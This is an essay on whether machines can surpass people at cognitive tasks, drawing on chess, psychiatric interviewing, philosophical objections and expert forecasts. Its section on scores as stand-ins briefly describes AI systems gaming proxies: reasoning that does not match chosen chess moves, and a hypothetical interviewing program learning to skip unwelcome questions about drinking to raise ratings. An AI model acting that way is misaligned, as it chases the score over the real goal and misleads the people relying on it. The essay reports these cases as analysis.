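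But researchers prefer tasks that look feasible and that they can score. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an online essay, points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have objective answers that are quick to check. We could see thirty successes on such tasks and still know almost nothing about tasks that are slow or impossible to check. A list of tasks machines have mastered also leaves out everything researchers tried and gave up on.

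Filtering out questions that leading models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, makes models look worse than they are at first and then makes their progress look too fast. Suppose two equally good models each answer 60% of a large set of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the designers keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% on the finished test while the second scores 60%. If the second model came out six months later, a graph of the scores would show a 60-point improvement even though the models are equally good.

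Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. It probably explains only part of Stanford HAI's finding, in its 2026 AI Index, that models take only months to saturate tests that should have stayed difficult for years.

### What made chess tractable

Chess has five features that help a machine a great deal, and few other tasks have all five. The rules are exact, so a program can always determine which moves are legal. A game simulated on a computer is exactly like a real one. Nobody can dispute the result. Practice games take very little time, which is why AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself. And everything that matters is visible on the board.

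| Feature | Chess | Mathematical proof | Programming | Diagnostic interviewing | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes, in a formal language such as Lean | Yes for the code, no for what users want | Only in a fully structured interview | No |
| Perfect simulator | Yes | Yes, a proof checker | Nearly, since a computer can run the program | No, simulated patients only resemble real ones | No |
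| Unambiguous result | Yes | Yes for validity, no for importance | Partly, since tests can miss faults | No, experts often disagree | Partly, since profit is measurable but depends on luck |
| Unlimited cheap practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on simulated patients | No, big decisions take years to play out |
| All relevant information available | Yes | Yes | Usually, apart from users' intentions | No, patients forget and conceal things | No, rivals keep their plans secret |

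Proving theorems and programming are the most like chess, and language models have improved fastest at them. Interviewing is much less like chess, though the MINI comes closer than a psychodynamic interview, and running a company is hardly like chess at all.

Simon and Newell knew about this distinction in 1957. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known method. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has an ill-structured problem, because her answer has to be in words and her goal is vague. Simon and Newell thought most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured. But they believed programs using rules of thumb would soon solve such problems, which was far too optimistic.

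Machines can do without some of these features. Poker players hide their cards, yet a program has beaten five top professionals at one table. Translation has no exact rules and no simulator, but language models learned to do it well from examples that people had written. This method works best when good examples are plentiful. A model trained this way can beat each of the people who wrote the examples by combining what they knew. But to get far beyond all of them, as engines did in chess, it needs some other way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

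### Learning from checkable results

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model at tasks whose results a computer can check. If three of the model's 100 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, perhaps five will pass after training. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, because the tests show which attempts succeeded. If all 100 attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce, and the developers need an easier problem or a way to give partial credit.

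*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* turns this into a general rule that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, a computer can check many solutions at once within seconds, and the check closely tracks quality and can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

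People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a programming problem. A hospital could do something similar for interviews by following thousands of patients for a year and recording what happened to them. This would be expensive, but the hospital would only have to do it once for each set of patients.

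The general argument also requires skill on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Skill at chess doesn't seem to carry over much. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a language model trained on chess became much better at chess, but its scores on most other tests stayed about the same.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on a wider range of subjects, before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, each on a different kind of problem. Training on mathematics also helped with programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine.

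Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, got a more encouraging result. They trained one small model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, and its win rate on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9%.

Another copy trained on 5,000 open-ended requests instead. No program could check its answers, so a separate model, trained on people's preferences, scored them. This copy did almost as well at programming (82.3%) and reached 61.2% on the conversation test. A model can therefore learn to reason without checkable answers.

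The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Yin and colleagues used one with little or no training in following requests, so almost any further training might have helped it. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues examined could already follow requests, so they had less room to improve. Today's best models are far larger than those either team used, and may transfer skills between tasks better. Another language model judged the conversation test, so the 61.2% may partly measure how well the trained model learned to produce answers that a language model rates highly.

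### When the score is only a stand-in

A chess program that maximises its score wins games, which is what its developers want. For most tasks, the score is only a stand-in for the goal, so a system can raise the score without getting closer to the goal.

A language model that plays chess well may still explain its moves badly. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a model to name the best move directly and then used reinforcement learning. It played very well, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. When the first stage used sequences of several moves instead, the model played about as well and its reasoning did match. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model's "reasoning" about a chess position after reinforcement learning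 was a long string of unrelated words, including Thanksgiving, kidney and Denver.

The problem is worse when the score itself contains errors. Suppose a hospital tries out many styles of interviewing and chooses the one that patients rate highest. Each rating, S, is the sum of how good the interview really was, G, and how charming the interviewer was, E, all measured from the average. If G and E are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of an interview with rating S is

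S × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(E)),

where Var measures how widely each one varies. If quality and charm vary equally, an interview rated 2 points above average is probably only 1 point better than average. The other point is charm.

Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this because it keeps searching for new ways to raise the score. An interviewing program might learn to avoid questions about drinking because they annoy people. A similar worry applies to the interviewer that Google DeepMind trained on simulated patients, since a grading model rated its improvement as much larger than psychiatrists did.

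### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for them, which is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very difficult to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

The usual explanation is evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing, moving and avoiding predators, so our brains do these things very well and without conscious effort. Arithmetic and chess are recent inventions, and we do them slowly with a brain that evolved for other purposes. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. A person would need weeks, while a cheap smartphone can do more of them in one second than the person could in a lifetime.

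Current systems still show some of this pattern. A top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's report on the 2026 AI Index. Robots succeeded at about 12% of real household tasks, according to ScienceBlog, though physical tasks such as folding laundry fall outside a claim about cognitive tasks.

Still, the paradox has exceptions. Programs overtook people at sorting photographs into categories in 2015, years before they could write a decent essay. If the evolutionary explanation is right, interviewing should be harder for machines than chess, because people have been working out what others feel and hide for as long as people have existed. But by the same reasoning, machines should be bad at persuasion, and they have already beaten debate champions at it.

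### Why a test score means less for a machine

Exams for people can leave out easy abilities because people who can do the hard parts nearly always have them, but machines often lack them. Davis gives the example of a champion Go program that couldn't play at all on a board with 20 lines each way instead of 19, because its design allowed for only 361 points. A human beginner might not even notice the difference. Newer programs are more flexible, but a high score still doesn't guarantee the related abilities we would expect in a person.

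A machine can also pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Davis describes a set of sentence pairs in which a program had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Programs did well, but researchers found that they could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. The writers of the pairs had often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not", and the programs had learned to associate such words with contradiction.

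*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, shows the same difficulty in placing people and models on one scale of ability. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people and used to be hard for machines, and had tested experts on advanced science. The lab got a sensible order only after removing eight of the benchmarks.

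### Advantages that don't depend on the record

Some reasons to expect machines to surpass people don't depend on past successes. Computers calculate quickly, have enormous and reliable memories, and don't get tired. Programs are also quick to copy. Training each psychiatrist takes more than a decade, but once a program can do the job, another computer can have a copy within minutes.

Copies can also pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies of an interviewing program each interviewed 20 patients a day, together they would interview 20,000 a day, as many as a psychiatrist who assesses 500 new patients a year would see in 40 years. To pool what the copies learned, the developers would have to collect the interviews, find out which diagnoses were right and train the program again.

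These advantages help a lot when thinking is the bottleneck, but less when results take a long time to arrive. A program could draft a thousand business strategies in a morning and still have to wait three years to learn whether the one it chose had worked. Pooling would help a little, since copies running many companies could learn from one another, but people would first have to trust them to run the companies.

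Unlike a chess engine, the same language model can play chess, translate a contract and interview a patient, so improving the model may help with all three. This is a much better reason than Deep Blue's success to expect progress on many tasks at once, although the training studies show that gains on one task don't always carry over to others.

### How wide is the human range?

On many tasks, machines are now better than the average person but worse than the best. How soon they will overtake the best depends on how wide the gap is between the two. One argument that it must be narrow is that all human brains have nearly the same design, so a village idiot and Einstein would be close together on a scale from a mouse to the most capable possible mind. If so, a machine that had reached the village idiot's level would need only a little more work to pass Einstein.

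AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this. In some laboratories, the best researchers were at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored 0 and somebody scored 100. Similar designs can also perform very differently. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean improving a working machine is easy. If people differ mainly because of harmful mutations, their differences reveal little about how hard it is to build something better than the best of them.

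AI Impacts, a research group, also collected dates for how long machines took to cross the range.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than the best | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to strong professional | About 21 years |
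| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Some of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program played at about beginner level, to 2006, when an engine's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Engine and human ratings come from separate lists and aren't really comparable, but Kramnik also lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. Grace had to rely on informed guesses about the early programs in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) used wins against people instead of ratings.

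The three years for photographs may reflect the narrow range of human skill at the task more than the speed of machine progress. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its untrained level from five people, who got between 74% and 89% right. The trained level came from the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got about 95% right. Nobody practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories for a lifetime, whereas some chess professionals started playing at the age of five. The human range is probably widest for skills that people practise for decades, such as psychiatric interviewing.

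Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, is the closest of these tasks to diagnosis by interview. Automated systems started just below expert level but still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the pooled opinion of several experts, as it often is in psychiatry.

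Language models have moved faster. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that they passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in December 2022 and experts in the relevant field in May 2025, less than two and a half years later. These dates are approximate because the lab's figures for most groups of people rest on only two to four results. The benchmarks also use questions with known answers, and the lab warns that an expert score doesn't mean a model can do an expert's job. But far more money and computing power now go into AI than ever went into chess, so tasks that suit language models will probably take less time to go from average to expert performance than earlier tasks did.

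### Which version of the argument survives?

The second premise, that nothing important separates the tasks machines have mastered from the rest, is false. Machines have mostly mastered tasks whose results a computer can check, or for which people have written down many good examples. A narrower argument still holds for tasks that a computer can score quickly and accurately and that a system can practise cheaply under realistic conditions. Machines will probably surpass the best people at these tasks once developers make a serious effort.

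The MINI could meet these conditions fairly soon. Its questions and rules are already fixed, and it mainly lacks a large set of patients whose diagnoses are more reliable than one clinician's opinion. Psychodynamic interviews would take much longer, because experts would first have to agree on what later event would show that a formulation was right.

There is no comparable way to practise running a company, so a machine would have to learn the skills elsewhere and transfer them. That could well happen, since language models have already learned to do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. But success at chess is no reason to expect it, and the experiments on training have had conflicting results.

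## Are there tasks at which a machine could never surpass people?

There are probably no such tasks if only the result counts. The best-known objections either fail or limit how a machine could do a task, but not how well. But some tasks, such as apologising for something one has done, require a person, and a machine can't take these over just by becoming more capable. Some psychoanalysts believe their work is one of them.

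### From brains to machines

The usual argument that machines could match people at everything starts from the brain. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts follow natural laws, and every organ in the body seems to fit that definition. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person.

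If the argument works, an emulation of the world's best psychiatric interviewer would interview about as well as she does. Emulating her brain more accurately wouldn't make it better than her. But Chalmers points out that emulations could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and that engineers might modify them to be more intelligent. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, but a faster emulation would win many contests with a deadline. Speed would help less in an interview, because the patient would still talk at the usual pace.

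People might also be at or near the limit of possible intelligence, in which case nothing could get far ahead of them. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so close to the limit. Chess supports his view, since engines now play far better than the best human players.

The argument is about what is possible in principle, and emulation might never be practical. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that a programmer would first need to know which physical properties of the brain a simulation can leave out. If only the pattern of signals between brain cells matters, the simulation could omit most of the chemistry inside each cell. If the chemistry matters too, the simulation would need far more computing power. But language models don't emulate brains, so machines could surpass people without anyone solving this problem.

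Opponents of the argument reject different premises. Some dualists deny that the brain is a machine, because they think something nonphysical influences what people do. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The philosopher J. R. Lucas also thought, on mathematical grounds, that people were more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could emulate human thinking.

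The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block reject the last premise, arguing that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Even if they are right, their objection doesn't limit how well a machine could play chess, because an emulated grandmaster would win the same games without a mind.

### The objections Turing answered

Several popular objections are older than AI research. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had planned, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Critics later turned this into the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him all the time. A person can know all of a program's rules without knowing what follows from them. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original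 work hadn't grown out of what they had been taught.

Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice can surprise people too. The program that learned to beat KataGo at Go is better evidence, because nobody taught it the trick of surrounding a ring of stones, and a Go expert on the team that built it learned the trick by studying its games. The program found the trick, whether or not the team deserves the credit.

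Other critics told Turing that a machine would never be able to do some particular thing, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noted that they usually gave no reasons, and thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People who conclude that machines will master everything because they have mastered chess and mathematics may be making the same mistake.

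Turing also considered the argument that people can't be machines because they don't live by a complete set of rules. No rulebook can tell a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. Turing agreed that no such rulebook exists, but he distinguished the rules people consciously follow from the natural laws that govern their bodies. Those laws still apply to the brain of a driver who has no rule for a broken traffic light.

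Failing to find the laws wouldn't show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson instead said that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing doubted that Jefferson would hold to this if the machine could also discuss its choice of words intelligently. In any case, Jefferson's condition is about how the sonnet came to be written, so it sets no limit on how good the sonnet could be.

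### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989, 1994) tried to prove that people can do some mathematics that no computer can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which derive statements of arithmetic from fixed starting points by fixed rules, as a computer program could. For any such system F that can do enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

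Lucas's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the same arithmetic as a certain mathematician.
2. The machine works by some formal system F, so it can't prove F's statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the machine can't do everything she can.

The same reasoning would apply to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine could equal a human mind.

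Most critics think the argument fails at the third step. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything she can prove, so it would be extremely complicated, and she may have no way to check that it is consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing one as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

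Penrose replied that mathematicians can know their methods are sound, at least in principle. Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption is the problem, because a reasoner who is certain of their own soundness can be led into a contradiction whether or not they are a machine.

People also face this kind of limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This doesn't make the rest of us better philosophers than Lucas. Turing had already made a similar point about machines. A person who finds a question that one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, and another machine may be able to answer it.

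Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for performance would be tiny. A machine would be unable to prove a statement constructed specifically to defeat it, a task with little practical use. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think the machine would be worse than people at ordinary mathematical research, let alone at interviewing.

Penrose's version has wider implications, because he thinks human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can imitate. There is little evidence for such processes. Chalmers points out that if they did exist, engineers might be able to build a device that used them too. Penrose's argument would then apply to ordinary computers but not to such devices.

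### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Dreyfus started criticising AI research in the 1960s, when most programs applied explicit rules to symbols. He thought experts didn't work this way. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill. They used examples such as driving and chess, but the stages also fit psychiatric interviewing.

| Stage | How the person works | What an interviewer might do |
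|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the situation | Asks every question in the printed order |
| Advanced beginner | Also recognises things that are hard to define | Notices that an answer sounds rehearsed |
| Competent | Picks a goal and concentrates on what serves it | Decides to spend most of the time on the patient's drinking |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Senses that the patient is ashamed and considers how to respond |
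| Expert | Usually sees what to do as well | Stays silent at the right moment and can't fully explain why |

In one experiment, the Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Since the addition occupied his conscious reasoning, he must have been choosing most of his moves in some other way.

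The Dreyfus brothers concluded that programs following rules would generally not get beyond competence. Chess programs have passed that limit in two ways. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anything like an expert's intuition, because it could search so many positions. Later programs acquired something closer to intuition. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a neural network to choose moves without searching ahead, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, above the site's median grandmaster. Nobody gave it rules for choosing good moves. Dreyfus was largely right about human skill and about the programs of his time, but wrong if he meant that every machine would need explicit rules.

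Hubert Dreyfus knew that neural networks were different from rule-based programs. In his 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a similar body. For example, somebody who has never been tired or hungry might misjudge what a parent of three will put up with at the end of a long day.

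The evidence on whether some cognitive tasks require a body is mixed. Language models have no bodies, yet they have learned enough about people from text to out-persuade debate champions. They still make mistakes when judging positions and directions in pictures, though, a skill that children learn partly by moving around. If a body were essential for some tasks, engineers could try to give a machine one. Dreyfus's argument therefore makes some ways of building a machine less promising, but it doesn't identify a task that every machine must fail.

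### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious recent objection. It accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, but claims to prove that no practical method can produce a system with human-like cognition by learning from data. According to the paper, the problem is intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that it would soon exceed the capacity of even the largest computers.

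They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

probability that A's behaviour in situation s is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that people might display in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display 50 of them, chance is 5%. Dr Ingenia needs to do only a little better than that, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

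The proof connects her problem to a puzzle. Someone supplies examples of inputs with yes/no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, this assumes that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.)

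Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, there would be a pattern, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which would contradict Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

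Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The contradiction arises only if Dr Ingenia's method works on the puzzle's examples, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. But she needs it to work only on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method could use this structure to learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

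Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would prove too much. Its mathematics isn't specific to human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like cognition" with "sorting the photographs in ImageNet" and prove that machines can't learn that task, which they learned years ago. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and then showing that this behaviour is hard to learn. Some part of human behaviour might be unlearnable, such as the coded messages people produce with a secret key. But other people could not predict those messages without the key either, so this would not be an interesting limit on machines. A proof would probably also have to account for the way every learning method favours some patterns over others, since a method that favours the right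 patterns can succeed where an unguided search would take impractically long.

Guerzhoy's criticism of the proof seems correct, though he doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like cognition. Children also give us reason to doubt the proof. They learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, so at least some learners can solve the problem, but evolution has given children a head start.

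Even a sound proof would mainly be about imitation. A chess engine plays moves that few people would consider, so it might do badly on a test of human-likeness while winning every game. Van Rooij and colleagues are largely concerned with whether AI systems are good models of the human mind, and they call current systems "decoys". A decoy can still beat a grandmaster or raise more money than a canvasser. But they also say that the errors of AI systems can't stay small as situations become more complex, and they apply this to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. Such errors would limit performance, but this claim depends on the proof.

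### When the task requires a person

Suppose a man forgets his sister's wedding. A language model may well write a better apology than he can, but it can't apologise for him. His sister wants him to admit that he hurt her, and a letter he had no part in doesn't do that. A recovering alcoholic can tell a newcomer about her own first sober year, whereas a machine could only invent one or repeat someone else's.

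These count as cognitive tasks because they depend on communicating. One way to recognise them is to ask whether people would still think they had got what they wanted after learning that a machine had done the work. Someone who needs a tax return would think so if the figures were right, but the sister probably wouldn't.

Psychoanalysis is a harder case because an analyst's assessment interview is only partly a measurement. The interview produces a rating or prediction that may or may not be accurate, and a machine could in principle be more accurate, although experts still did better than machines at semi-structured interviews in the latest comparisons.

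But treatment is also a relationship. Patients come to feel about their analyst as they once felt about a parent or another important person, which analysts call transference. The analyst's own reactions, or countertransference, help show how the patient affects other people. An analyst who gets bored whenever a patient talks about his wife may wonder whether the patient is holding back his feelings.

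Analysts such as Neal Vorus therefore hold that the other party has to be a person who can be affected. One reason may be that, as the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott thought, patients sometimes need to attack the analyst and find that the analyst survives without retaliating. A woman might be furious that her analyst is taking August off, and expect him to punish her or give up on her. In September he is there, still interested, although what she said hurt him. She would learn much less from a program that was still there in September, because nothing she said could have hurt it.

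Vorus thinks a machine can't do psychoanalysis at all, however well it chooses its words. Weizenbaum, by contrast, thought that building a computer therapist would be wrong even if it worked.

### Can a patient have a relationship with a machine?

The opposing view is that patients do form real attachments to machines. People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s even though it could not understand them. When the company behind Replika, which many people used as a companion, removed the chatbot's erotic features in 2023, some users described something like grief.

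A randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) gives some clinical evidence. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, and its members rated their working relationship with the program about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists. But it is easy to do better than a waiting list, and four weeks of practical help is very different from years of analysis.

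Analysts can accept all this. They can agree that the patient feels something and still deny that anyone feels anything in return. Questionnaires about the working relationship typically include a question about whether patients believe their therapist likes them. A patient can answer yes about a chatbot, but that only shows what the patient believes.

Two claims about psychoanalysis are easy to confuse. The first is that patients get better only if a real person is there. Researchers could test this by comparing long treatments with analysts and with machines, and the machines might do better. The second is that patients want a relationship with a person as part of analysis, whatever it does for their symptoms. No trial could refute this, but it is a claim about what people value, and patients may disagree.

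The claim that an analyst must be human may also be too strong. Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important parts of a mind, including consciousness. If he is right, an emulation of an analyst could be hurt by what a patient said, and so might meet Vorus's condition without being human. Searle would answer that it only behaved as if it were hurt. This disagreement may determine whether the machine is doing psychoanalysis at all, though it makes no difference to the result of a chess game.

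### The same words with a different label

In short written exchanges, people can hardly tell a machine from a therapist. Hatch and colleagues (2025) showed 830 people replies by therapists and ChatGPT to short descriptions of couples' problems. Participants recognised the therapists' replies as human 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's as artificial 51.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on qualities such as empathy and cultural competence.

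The psychologist Molly Crockett objected in the *Guardian* that contests like this one are rigged in favour of machines. They reduce a human ability to the part a language model can do, such as writing a paragraph of sympathetic text, and the model is then declared the winner. A therapist normally listens to a couple, watches their faces, asks questions and sees them again the next week. In this experiment the therapists could do none of these things, and the people who rated the replies weren't their patients.

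Crockett's criticism is fair if someone takes the experiment to show that ChatGPT is a better therapist. But the result still has some value, because many people now ask for advice in writing. The objection applies less to the Philippine recruitment experiment, because its AI system held whole spoken conversations with real applicants.

Participants in the therapist study didn't know who had written each reply, but other experiments have varied what participants are told about the source. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then sent them a reply from either a person or an AI system, sometimes with a false label. The AI system's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

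Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants, who rated replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human author. Language models wrote all the replies, so the difference came from the label and not the writing. It was largest for replies that expressed shared feelings and care, and smaller for those that mainly showed understanding. That fits the analysts' view, since a machine might understand a person's problem but does not seem able to care about the person.

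There is a similar result for poetry, which bears on Jefferson's demand for a sonnet with feelings behind it. Porter and Machery (2024) found that ordinary readers couldn't distinguish ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets and tended to rate ChatGPT's higher, but they rated poems lower when told that AI had written them.

A machine can make up for a lower rating by writing better replies. Suppose readers give a machine's reply 7.5 out of 10 and a therapist's reply 7 when they don't know the source, and knowing that a person wrote it adds one point. The machine's reply then scores half a point higher without labels and half a point lower with them. If a better model's replies are worth 8.5, they score higher in both cases. The labelling experiments therefore don't show that there is anything a machine can never do. A task would stay out of reach only if knowing that a person wrote the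 reply added more than any improvement in the writing could, as is probably true of an apology.

### Why people still watch people play chess

Chess players have faced superior machines for longer than any other profession, and they haven't lost their audience. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million registered members in 2025. Engines have their own championship, where they play far better than any grandmaster, but few people follow it. Spectators at human events can often see an engine's evaluation on the screen, so they notice a grandmaster's mistake before he does. They still watch because they want to know whether a nervous 18-year-old will hold on against a champion.

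Machines have thus surpassed people at playing chess but not at being chess players whom the public cares about. Not every skill is valued more when a person performs it. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic all day, and nobody kept them on just because they were human. Therapy probably falls somewhere in between. Chess fans lose nothing when a grandmaster plays worse than an engine, whereas a patient who stays with a less effective therapist may be depressed for longer. Some patients will accept that risk to have a human therapist, and others will choose whichever treatment works better.

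## When do experts expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything?

Median forecasts range from 2027 to 2098, depending on who answers, when they answer and how they interpret "everything". AI researchers' forecasts have moved forward by about two decades since 2016, meaning they expect it sooner. Independent forecasters have recently underestimated near-term progress, while the boldest predictions by heads of AI companies have failed or are still unresolved.

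### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, says that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes physical tasks such as plumbing, so it requires more than the three-step claim does.

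The surveys also ask about full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, counts labour as fully automated once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody has replaced the workers. Respondents had to ignore any advantage people have simply because they are human, such as being acceptable as jurors.

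The researchers put the two dates decades apart, though the dates ought to be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

| Answers collected | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
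| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups' forecasts can hardly both be right. The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon may well choose a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

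If rewording a question can move the answer by 69 years, a median of 2047 isn't accurate to within a few years. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, while those in the 2024 survey expected it in 18. Eight years passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

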